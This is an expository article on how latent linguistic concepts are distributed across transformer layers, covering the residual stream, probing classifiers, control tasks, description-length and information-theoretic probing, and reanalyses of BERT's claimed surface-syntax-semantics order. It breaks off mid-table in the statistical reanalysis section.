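# Latent Concepts in Language Models and How They Are Distributed Across Layers

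## What are latent concepts and layers in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the text around them. It turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a word at a given layer is the word's hidden representation. Words that are alike in some respect often have vectors that lie close together or share a direction. Such a group or direction is a latent concept, a category that the model's representations set apart without anyone having supplied it. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) found groups of superlative adjectives, places in Germany and sums of money in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018.

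Researchers look for latent concepts to find out what a model has learned about language and which layers hold that information. Since 2019, much of this work has focused on the claim that early layers hold information about the form of words, middle layers about grammar, and late layers about meaning. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know what a layer does to a vector and what researchers count as a concept.

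### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara's review of work on linguistic knowledge, uses the example sentence "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Short, common words are usually single tokens, while the tokenizer may split a rarer word such as "housekeeping" into several.

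The embedding layer then looks up a starting vector for each token. In BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), this vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input segments it belongs to. The model has not yet used the neighbouring words, so the vector for "dog" would be the same if a different animal had chased it.

The layers bring in the context. The smaller version of BERT has 12 of them and works with vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 and vectors of 1,024. Each layer has two parts. Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this for layer $\ell$ as

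$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming vector and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network. (Layer normalization, a rescaling step whose place differs between architectures, complicates the sum a little.) Applying the equation from the first layer to the last gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}\right),$$

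so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that any layer has added along the way.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its output back. What a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it and writing its negative, which clears space for something else.

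If layers add to the stream and seldom erase from it, then a word's spelling may still be recoverable near the top, and "syntax is in the middle layers" can only mean that syntax is easiest to read out from those layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, notes that studies typically describe the middle layers this way, as holding syntactic information more strongly but not exclusively.

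Space in the stream is also limited. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that in the idealised transformers theorists build by hand, each layer usually fills components of the vector that were still zero, and every component receives its value once. Trained models have too few dimensions for this. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the units in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Different pieces of information have to share the same components, so much of the research looks for directions in the whole vector instead of expecting each component to represent one concept.

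After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalized final vector by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L)).$$

### Encoders and decoders

The type of model determines which word these probabilities are for. BERT is an encoder, so attention at each position can use tokens on both sides. Devlin and colleagues trained it by choosing 15% of the tokens at random and having the model recover the originals. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol. Because that symbol never appears when people later adapt the model to a task, they replaced 10% of the chosen tokens with random ones and left another 10% unchanged. The GPT models and Meta's Llama models are decoders. Attention in a decoder can't use tokens to the right, and the model is trained to predict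 the next token.

In the example sentence, an encoder's vector for "cat" can include the information that the cat is the one sleeping. A decoder computes its vector for "cat" from "The cat" alone, so only the vectors at later tokens can include that information. BERT also uses its last vector at a position to identify the token there, whereas a decoder uses its last vector at "cat" to assign a probability to the next token, "that". Late layers in an encoder and a decoder therefore don't correspond straightforwardly.

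Most of the evidence on syntax comes from encoders. In the database Graichen and colleagues assembled up to July 2025, 59% of studies examined only bidirectional models such as BERT, 28% examined only decoders, and 13% examined both. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of all individual results, and 69% of the articles covered only English.

### From pieces of words to words

Linguistic categories apply to words, but a language model produces a vector for each token. When a word is split into several tokens, researchers need a rule to get a single vector for the word, which they call pooling. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compares keeping only the first token's vector, keeping only the last, taking a weighted sum of the two, averaging all the vectors, and training a small network to combine them. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023)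 describes another trained rule, attention pooling, in which a learned query vector determines how much weight each token receives.

Representing a word by its last piece instead of the average of its pieces can change results by more than many of the differences researchers want to interpret. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from frozen hidden representations, on two multilingual models. For mT5, accuracy across languages and tasks averaged 82.57% with the last piece and 75.28% with the average of the pieces. For ByT5, which splits text into bytes, it was 82.86% and 76.40%. The last piece probably does better because it carries most of a word's grammatical marking. In a decoder, it is also the only piece whose representation can draw on the whole word.

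Dalvi and colleagues averaged the pieces. Their method groups words instead of training a probe for grammatical form, so the seven-point gap does not apply directly to it, but averaging may well have blurred the endings of longer words in their data.

### Form, grammar and meaning

The same sentence can illustrate the kinds of information that a hidden representation may contain.

- Surface information concerns the form of a word as a string of characters. "The" begins with a capital letter. Many papers call this lexical information.
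- Morphological information concerns the internal structure of words. "Chased" consists of "chase" and a past-tense ending.
- Syntactic information concerns how words combine. "Cat" is the subject of "is", although "dog" stands closer to the verb.
- Semantic information concerns meaning. "Dog" names an animal.

One word usually carries all of these at once, and they overlap more than the list suggests. A suffix is a string of letters, but it often marks grammar too. Parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) are even harder to classify. Rocchetti and Ferrara reproduce a table that lists them under syntax, Dalvi and colleagues tabulate them with morphology and semantics, and Graichen and colleagues put them in a class of lexical properties within their survey of syntax. Two studies could therefore find part-of-speech information at the same depth and report it as evidence about different linguistic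 levels.

### What counts as a concept

Work on latent concepts usually starts from Stock's (2010) definition, quoted by Dalvi and colleagues, of a concept as "a class containing certain objects as elements, where the objects have certain ...". In their own work, Dalvi and colleagues loosen this to a group of words that are meaningful, in the sense that some linguistic relation connects them. Words that begin with "anti" form a surface concept, first-person singular verbs a morphological one, words in a certain position in the sentence a syntactic one, and names of ice-hockey teams a semantic one.

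The members of these groups are words in context, so the same word can belong to different groups. For example, the number 9.6 can belong to one group in "9.6 percent" and to another in "9.6 billion euros". The members of a group can also share more than one property. One group in BERT consists of hyphenated adjectives, so it is both a surface and a morphological concept.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a rival definition, in which a concept is a hidden variable $z_i$, such as tense, plurality or topic, that has a fixed number of possible values and helps to generate the text. Past-tense verbs are a whole concept under the first definition but only one value of the concept "tense" under this one. The paper argues that next-token training makes hidden representations approximately a linear mixture of the terms $\log p(z_i \mid x)$, the log-probabilities of each variable's values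 given the text $x$. If so, concepts should correspond to directions that add up within one vector, and a search for them should try to separate the mixture. Grouping whole vectors by distance would leave several concepts mixed together. The argument depends on the assumption that such variables generate the text.

### Choosing the categories or finding them

Researchers can test whether a layer's representations distinguish between items on a list of human-defined concepts, such as "plural noun" or "words ending in -er". The results are easy to compare across layers and models because the categories stay fixed. But the test cannot detect concepts outside the list. Standard part-of-speech tags put all numbers in one class, so they would not reveal the split between percentages and money. A name tagger would label both baseball players and soccer players "person", although BERT's groups separate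 them. The list also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it.

The alternative is to let groups emerge from the representations, for example by clustering vectors that lie close together, and then ask what their members have in common. This can reveal categories that linguists would not have thought to test, but it can also miss properties that the model represents. A property may be present in every vector and still form no group if other properties affect the distances more. The results also depend on which words are included. To keep the computation manageable, Dalvi and colleagues left out words that occurred more than ten times and closed-class words such as articles and prepositions. These words express much of English grammar, so a scarcity of syntactic groups in their results is weak evidence that BERT lacks syntactic concepts. The method also relies on people to recognise what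 the members of a group share. Annotators judged 36 of the 279 groups they examined not to be meaningful, but Dalvi and colleagues leave open the possibility that BERT has learned relations between words that people cannot recognise.

### The methods and their surveys

Five kinds of methods recur in the literature. Probing takes the first approach, clustering takes the second, and work on neurons includes both. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Geometric measures, used in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, describe the shape of the vectors at each layer without using linguistic categories.

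| Method | Input | Output | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Hidden representations from one layer, with a label for each word or sentence | A classifier and its accuracy | Yes |
| Clustering | Hidden representations of many words from one layer | Groups of words | No, but the groups need names afterwards |
| Neuron analysis | A neuron's activations over a body of text, or a chosen concept | A concept for the neuron, or a ranking of neurons for the concept | Depends on the method |
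| Sparse autoencoder | The hidden representation of one token at one layer | A few active dictionary features | No, but the features need descriptions afterwards |
| Geometric measures | Hidden representations of many tokens, layer by layer | Numbers that describe their shape, such as how many dimensions they fill | No |

Three surveys cover parts of this table in depth. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) compares methods for studying single neurons and small sets of them, which include inspecting activations by eye, searching a corpus for text that activates a neuron, training probes, and switching neurons off to observe the effect. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers the design, training, interpretation and evaluation of sparse autoencoders and their uses in large models. *Interpreting Language Models Through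 Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) covers how one language model can write a plain-language description of a part of another, and how to check that the description fits. These parts can be neurons, attention heads, dictionary features or circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task together.

The term "neuron" is defined differently across the surveys. Sajjad and colleagues use it for any single number in the output of any component, so a layer of the smaller BERT model has 768 neurons at its output. Feldhus and Kopf use it only for the units inside the feed-forward network, and the same layer has 3,072 of those.

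## How is the content of a layer measured?

Most claims about what a layer holds come from probing. Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the layer's hidden representations, and they take its accuracy as a sign of how well the representations encode that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the method to about 2015, when researchers first trained classifiers on static word vectors, which stay the same in every sentence. Researchers disagree about what a probe's accuracy measures.

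### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well each layer of a model encodes parts of speech. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay as they are. Otherwise, training could rearrange the representations to suit the test.
2. Run labelled sentences through the model and save each word's vector at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from these vectors.
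4. Measure its accuracy on sentences that were not in the training data.
5. Repeat with a new probe for every other layer.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, adds a bias $b$, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities, $p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can also detect properties that a linear probe cannot. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained both kinds of probe at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B.

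A probe's accuracy, such as 87.8%, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov lists the usual ones: always guessing the most common label, a probe on static word vectors, and a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes on random copies do surprisingly well because the copies' vectors still carry a good deal of information about the input. Even if a probe clearly beats all three baselines, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Testing whether it does requires experiments that alter the representations.

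### Edge probing

A part of speech belongs to one word, but much of syntax and semantics concerns phrases or relations between words. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing to test all of these in one format. The probe receives the vectors of one or two spans of text and predicts a label. The method is called edge probing because it treats a sentence's structure as a graph and predicts the labelled edges one at a time.

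In the example sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the correct label is "noun" for the span "brand", "verb phrase" for "is a global brand", and "organization" for "Disney". Coreference is the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, so the probe should output "yes" for "Disney" and "it". Other tasks cover grammatical relations, such as subject, and semantic roles, such as who pushed whom in "Mary pushed John".

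The probe first combines the vectors within each span into one vector using a learned weighted average. It then joins the two span vectors and passes them through a small MLP, which makes a yes-or-no prediction for each possible label. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The probe receives no vectors for words outside the spans, so to link "it" to "Disney", it has to rely on whatever the model has encoded about the rest of the sentence in the two span vectors.

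In edge probing, researchers give the probe the correct spans, so a good score shows only that the probe can label known phrases. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of a full parser, which must also find the phrases.

### Center of gravity and expected layer

Probing one layer at a time can miss information that is spread across several layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) therefore gave edge probes a mixture of layers. For token $i$, the probe receives the mixture

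$$m_i = \gamma \left( s_0 h_{i,0} + s_1 h_{i,1} + \dots + s_L h_{i,L} \right), \qquad (s_0, \dots, s_L) = \operatorname{softmax}(a_0, \dots, a_L).$$

Here $h_{i,\ell}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$. Training sets the numbers $a_\ell$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ together with the probe, separately for each task. The softmax makes the mixing weights $s_\ell$ positive and makes them add up to one. Their center of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by how much the probe relies on each layer:

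$$\text{center of gravity} = 0 \cdot s_0 + 1 \cdot s_1 + \dots + L \cdot s_L.$$

The second measure comes from cumulative scoring. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between two neighbouring scores, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

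$$g_\ell = \text{score}_\ell - \text{score}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{1 \cdot g_1 + 2 \cdot g_2 + \dots + L \cdot g_L}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L}.$$

Take an imaginary model with three layers above the embeddings.

| Layer | Mixing weight | Cumulative score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 88 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 90 | 2 |

The center of gravity is $0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.0$. The expected layer is $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 8 + 3 \times 2)/30 = (20 + 16 + 6)/30 = 1.4$.

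The two numbers differ because the expected layer depends mostly on easy examples. Most of the gain comes at layer 1, where a little context is enough to classify many examples. A probe with access to all the layers may put most weight on layer 3 if the vectors there contain the useful information from layer 1 and also help with the remaining hard examples. The same thing happened in the 24-layer BERT, where the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score.

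The expected layer also leaves out what layer 0 gets right and what the full model gets wrong, here 60 and 10 points. It can give odd results when an extra layer lowers the score, which Tenney and colleagues saw in the last one or two layers of BERT and attributed to overfitting. With cumulative scores of 60, 90, 90 and 85, the expected layer would be $(30 + 0 - 15)/25 = 0.6$, which is below layer 1, the lowest layer the formula counts. Niu, Lu and Penn object more fundamentally, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, that layer numbers give only an order and shouldn't be averaged at all.

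The center of gravity doesn't show how widely the weights are spread across layers. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of 12, and so does putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each distribution was from uniform. Mixing weights are also hard to compare if the vectors differ a lot in length between layers, since a longer vector needs less weight to have the same effect. This could matter in recent models. Li and Subramani found single activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

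### Has the probe learned the task itself?

All these measures assume that a probe's success reflects the representation. But if a vector identifies its word, a sufficiently powerful probe can memorize which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how much probes rely on such memorization.

Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", then every "dog" in the data is an adverb. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

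$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word, above a layer of context-free word vectors. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, which it could learn only by memorizing them, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer did barely better on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5.

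Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, mostly failed to fix this. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better, raising selectivity to 16.6 while barely changing accuracy on the real tags. But a linear probe isn't always the better choice. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP scored 92.3%, while a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. Some information about sentence structure may therefore need a more flexible probe.

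Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's two recurrent layers in opposite order, which is the most troubling result for comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess a word's part-of-speech tag without relying on a representation of parts of speech.

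Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it in the same form. But the control task has to suit the property being probed. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary word behind its forms ("walk" for "walked"). Accuracy was high in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero in every layer, which they attribute to surface correlations in the data. A simpler explanation is that the control was too similar to the real task. Both tasks largely involve recognising a word form and remembering its label, so the two accuracies should be close even if the representations encode lexemes well.

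Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences. Researchers now adapt the controls to the specific shortcut they are concerned a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper on written-out reasoning, uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

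The assumption that only the probe can solve a control task is also flawed, because a hidden representation usually identifies its word, and a random tag attached to the word can be read from that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that uses prompts to obtain the labels. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by this gap, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

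### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the probe but replaces accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without using the vectors, she needs $n \log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to communicate it.

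In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until all the labels have arrived. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

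For example, 1,000 words with four possible tags would take 2,000 bits without a probe. Suppose Alice sends the first 100 tags in 200 bits, the next 400 at one bit each, and the last 500 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 700 bits, which compresses the tags by a factor of almost three. The codes get short sooner when the tags are easy to learn from the representation than when the probe has to memorize them.

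The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. Training with this code also prunes the probe. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, an MLP that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units ended up with 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, but with 272 and 260 for random ones. The variational and online codes gave similar results, and the table shows the online codelengths in thousands of bits.

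| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. The code length is still shorter for the real tags, which indicates that they have more structure.

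Description length is also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed for training the probe, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% for layer 1 and 97.48% for layer 2. Layer 1 had the shortest code every time. The measure is still in use, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to phonological properties.

The two remedies give different results for ELMo. For parts of speech, layer 2 scores better on selectivity and layer 1 scores better on description length. Selectivity falls when word identity is easy to read from a layer, whereas word identity can help shorten the description. Which layer is better therefore depends on whether knowing a word's usual tag should count as knowing its part of speech.

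### Can a layer add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think it should count, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also question the purpose of probing. If its goal is to find out how much information a representation $R$ contains about a label $T$, the natural measure is mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

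the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Any real probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

A model computes its representation $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $R$ can't contain more information about a property $T$ than $S$ does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;S) \geq I(T;R)$. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, and the two sides are equal. BERT's representations at every layer would then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does.

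Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With randomly initialized weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts get different final vectors at their last token with probability one. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. At least one setting of the weights separates the prompts, which rules out the first case, and training almost surely never lands in the thin set. They also made about five billion comparisons and found no collisions at any layer of the models tested. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the vectors at a single layer of GPT-2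 Small.

The proof does not cover encoders such as BERT, and a decoder's vector contains nothing about the words to its right. Within those limits, a failed probe is not evidence that a layer has lost the information. Similarly, *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that a failed linear probe is generally taken to mean that the property is not linearly decodable at that point.

The consequence for layer-by-layer curves follows from a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes. A probe's average cross-entropy loss is

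$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{the probe's own error},$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The first term is the same for every layer. If no layer loses information, the second is too, so every difference between layers comes from the third. A peak in the middle layers then means that this kind of probe, with this much training data, finds the property easiest to extract there.

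Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues illustrate how much the third term matters. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. BERT appeared to contain more information about part-of-speech tags in only five of them, and in Turkish it appeared to contain 4.2% less. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText if its vectors identify their words. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on how easily information can be extracted, which then had no agreed definition.

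*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers one. An intercepted message in code may contain all the information about an opponent's plans and still be useless to anyone without the key. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader is able to apply:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](t)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

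If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and a layer can create usable information, as decryption does. Choosing a linear probe is therefore a hypothesis about the form in which the model encodes the property.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to return to the two layers of ELMo. They trained one probe on a word's layer-0 vector $B$ together with its vector $\phi(X)$ from a higher layer, and another on $B$ with zeros in place of the higher layer. The difference,

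$$\operatorname{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \operatorname{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]),$$

is what the higher layer contributes beyond word identity. Simply subtracting the score of a layer-0 probe had given 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. With the new method the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so layer 1 kept its lead but the gap shrank by half.

A similar effect appears in RoBERTa, a 12-layer variant of BERT. In the ordinary comparison, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. When the probe also received the layer-0 vector, the decline started at a much later layer, because the word alone could supply most of the lost information. For named entities and sentiment, adding this vector made no difference.

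## Did BERT process surface form, then syntax, then meaning?

The claim that BERT processes surface form first, then syntax, then meaning comes mainly from two 2019 probing studies. One probed whole sentences and the other words and phrases, and both reported roughly this order. A 2022 reanalysis of their results supported the claim that surface information is easiest to extract from the lower layers, but found only weak evidence that syntax comes before meaning. The full order stayed popular, and in 2025 Li and Subramani still described it as well established for early transformers.

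### Ten tasks on whole sentences

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) probed the 12-layer BERT with ten tasks from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence representations. Every BERT input begins with a special token, and each probe used that token's vector from a single layer.

| Task | Level | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
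|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | How long the sentence is | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Word content | Surface | Which target word the sentence contains | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | How deep the syntax tree is | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | Which phrases make up the top level of the tree | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
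| Bigram shift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
| Tense | Semantic | The tense of the main clause | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Subject number | Semantic | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Object number | Semantic | Whether the object is singular or plural | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
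| Odd man out | Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's lower layers contain surface information, its middle layers syntactic information and its upper layers semantic information. The two surface tasks fit this description well, since performance on both peaks in the early layers and then falls by more than 20 points.

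An untrained copy of BERT, with random weights, scored 90.9% on sentence length at layer 12, which is 21.4 points more than the trained model. BERT's early layers therefore don't need to work out sentence length. It is available from the start, and training makes it harder to read from the later layers. But the untrained copy scored close to zero on word content at every layer, so almost all of the trained model's accuracy on that task came from training.

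Three further experiments gave mixed results on syntax. The first tested agreement between subject and verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet". Nouns like "cabinet", which come between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number, are called attractors. Without attractors, probe accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With one attractor, it rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8. With four, the best result was 48.9% at layer 9, no better than chance. All these cases test syntax, so the number of layers a task needs depends on its difficulty as well as its linguistic level.

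In the second experiment, Jawahar and colleagues clustered vectors for phrases and compared the clusters with phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was best at layer 1 (0.38) and fell to 0.16 by layer 8. Phrase types are syntactic, so this result doesn't fit well with the idea that BERT processes syntax in its middle layers. One possible reason is that the first word often indicates the phrase type ("the" usually begins a noun phrase), and each phrase's vector included the vector of its first word.

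The third experiment fits the claimed order better. Jawahar and colleagues trained a simple network to reproduce BERT's vectors from each word's vector and position. In layers 1 to 4, positions counted from one end of the sentence gave a slightly closer fit than positions in a syntax tree. From layer 5 upwards, the tree positions gave the closest fit.

### Eight tasks on words and phrases

Tenney and colleagues applied edge probing to the 24-layer BERT and summarized each task by its center of gravity and its expected layer, as defined in the previous section. Part-of-speech tags came first, followed by constituents (phrase types), dependencies (grammatical relations between words), semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer model, with each task at about the same relative depth.

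The other three tasks were harder to assign to particular layers: named entities, relations between two expressions, and semantic proto-roles, which are properties such as whether a participant acts on purpose. For relations and proto-roles, the probes spread their mixing weights almost evenly over the layers, and their scores kept improving through nearly the whole model. The probes could already label many named entities at layer 1, but there was a long tail of harder cases. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on fewer layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has trouble representing these semantic properties or whether meaning is inherently harder to localize.

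Tenney and colleagues also looked at individual sentences to check whether the average order held. Most words were uninformative because probes tagged 89% of them correctly from layer 0 alone, so they searched for ambiguous cases. One was "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "Toronto" is a baseball team and "smoked" means "beat". With only the lowest layers of the 12-layer BERT, the entity probe labelled Toronto as a place. According to their poster, the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one being smoked by layers 2 to 3, and the entity label changed from place to organization afterwards, over layers 3 to 7. This reverses the average order, in which entities come before semantic roles.

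A second example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", is closer to the average order. "China Today" is a television network here, but the probes at first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. Its part-of-speech label changed in layers 3 to 5 and its entity label in layers 4 to 5. The reading in which the network did the blacking out appeared only later.

Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto case as a low-level decision that BERT revised using higher-level information. The only evidence for this is the order in which separately trained probes changed their predictions. Nobody removed the information about semantic roles to see whether the entity label would still change. The sentences were also selected for their ambiguity, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

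### Testing the order with statistics

Niu and colleagues noticed that the semantic tasks in the SentEval results mostly peak in the same layers as the syntactic ones. To measure this, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares tasks two at a time. If BERT handles syntax before meaning, a semantic task should peak in a later layer than a syntactic one. The table shows whether it does for each of the 15 pairs, with each task's best layer in parentheses.

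| | Tense (9) | Subject number (6) | Object number (7) | Odd man out (12) | Coordination inversion (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
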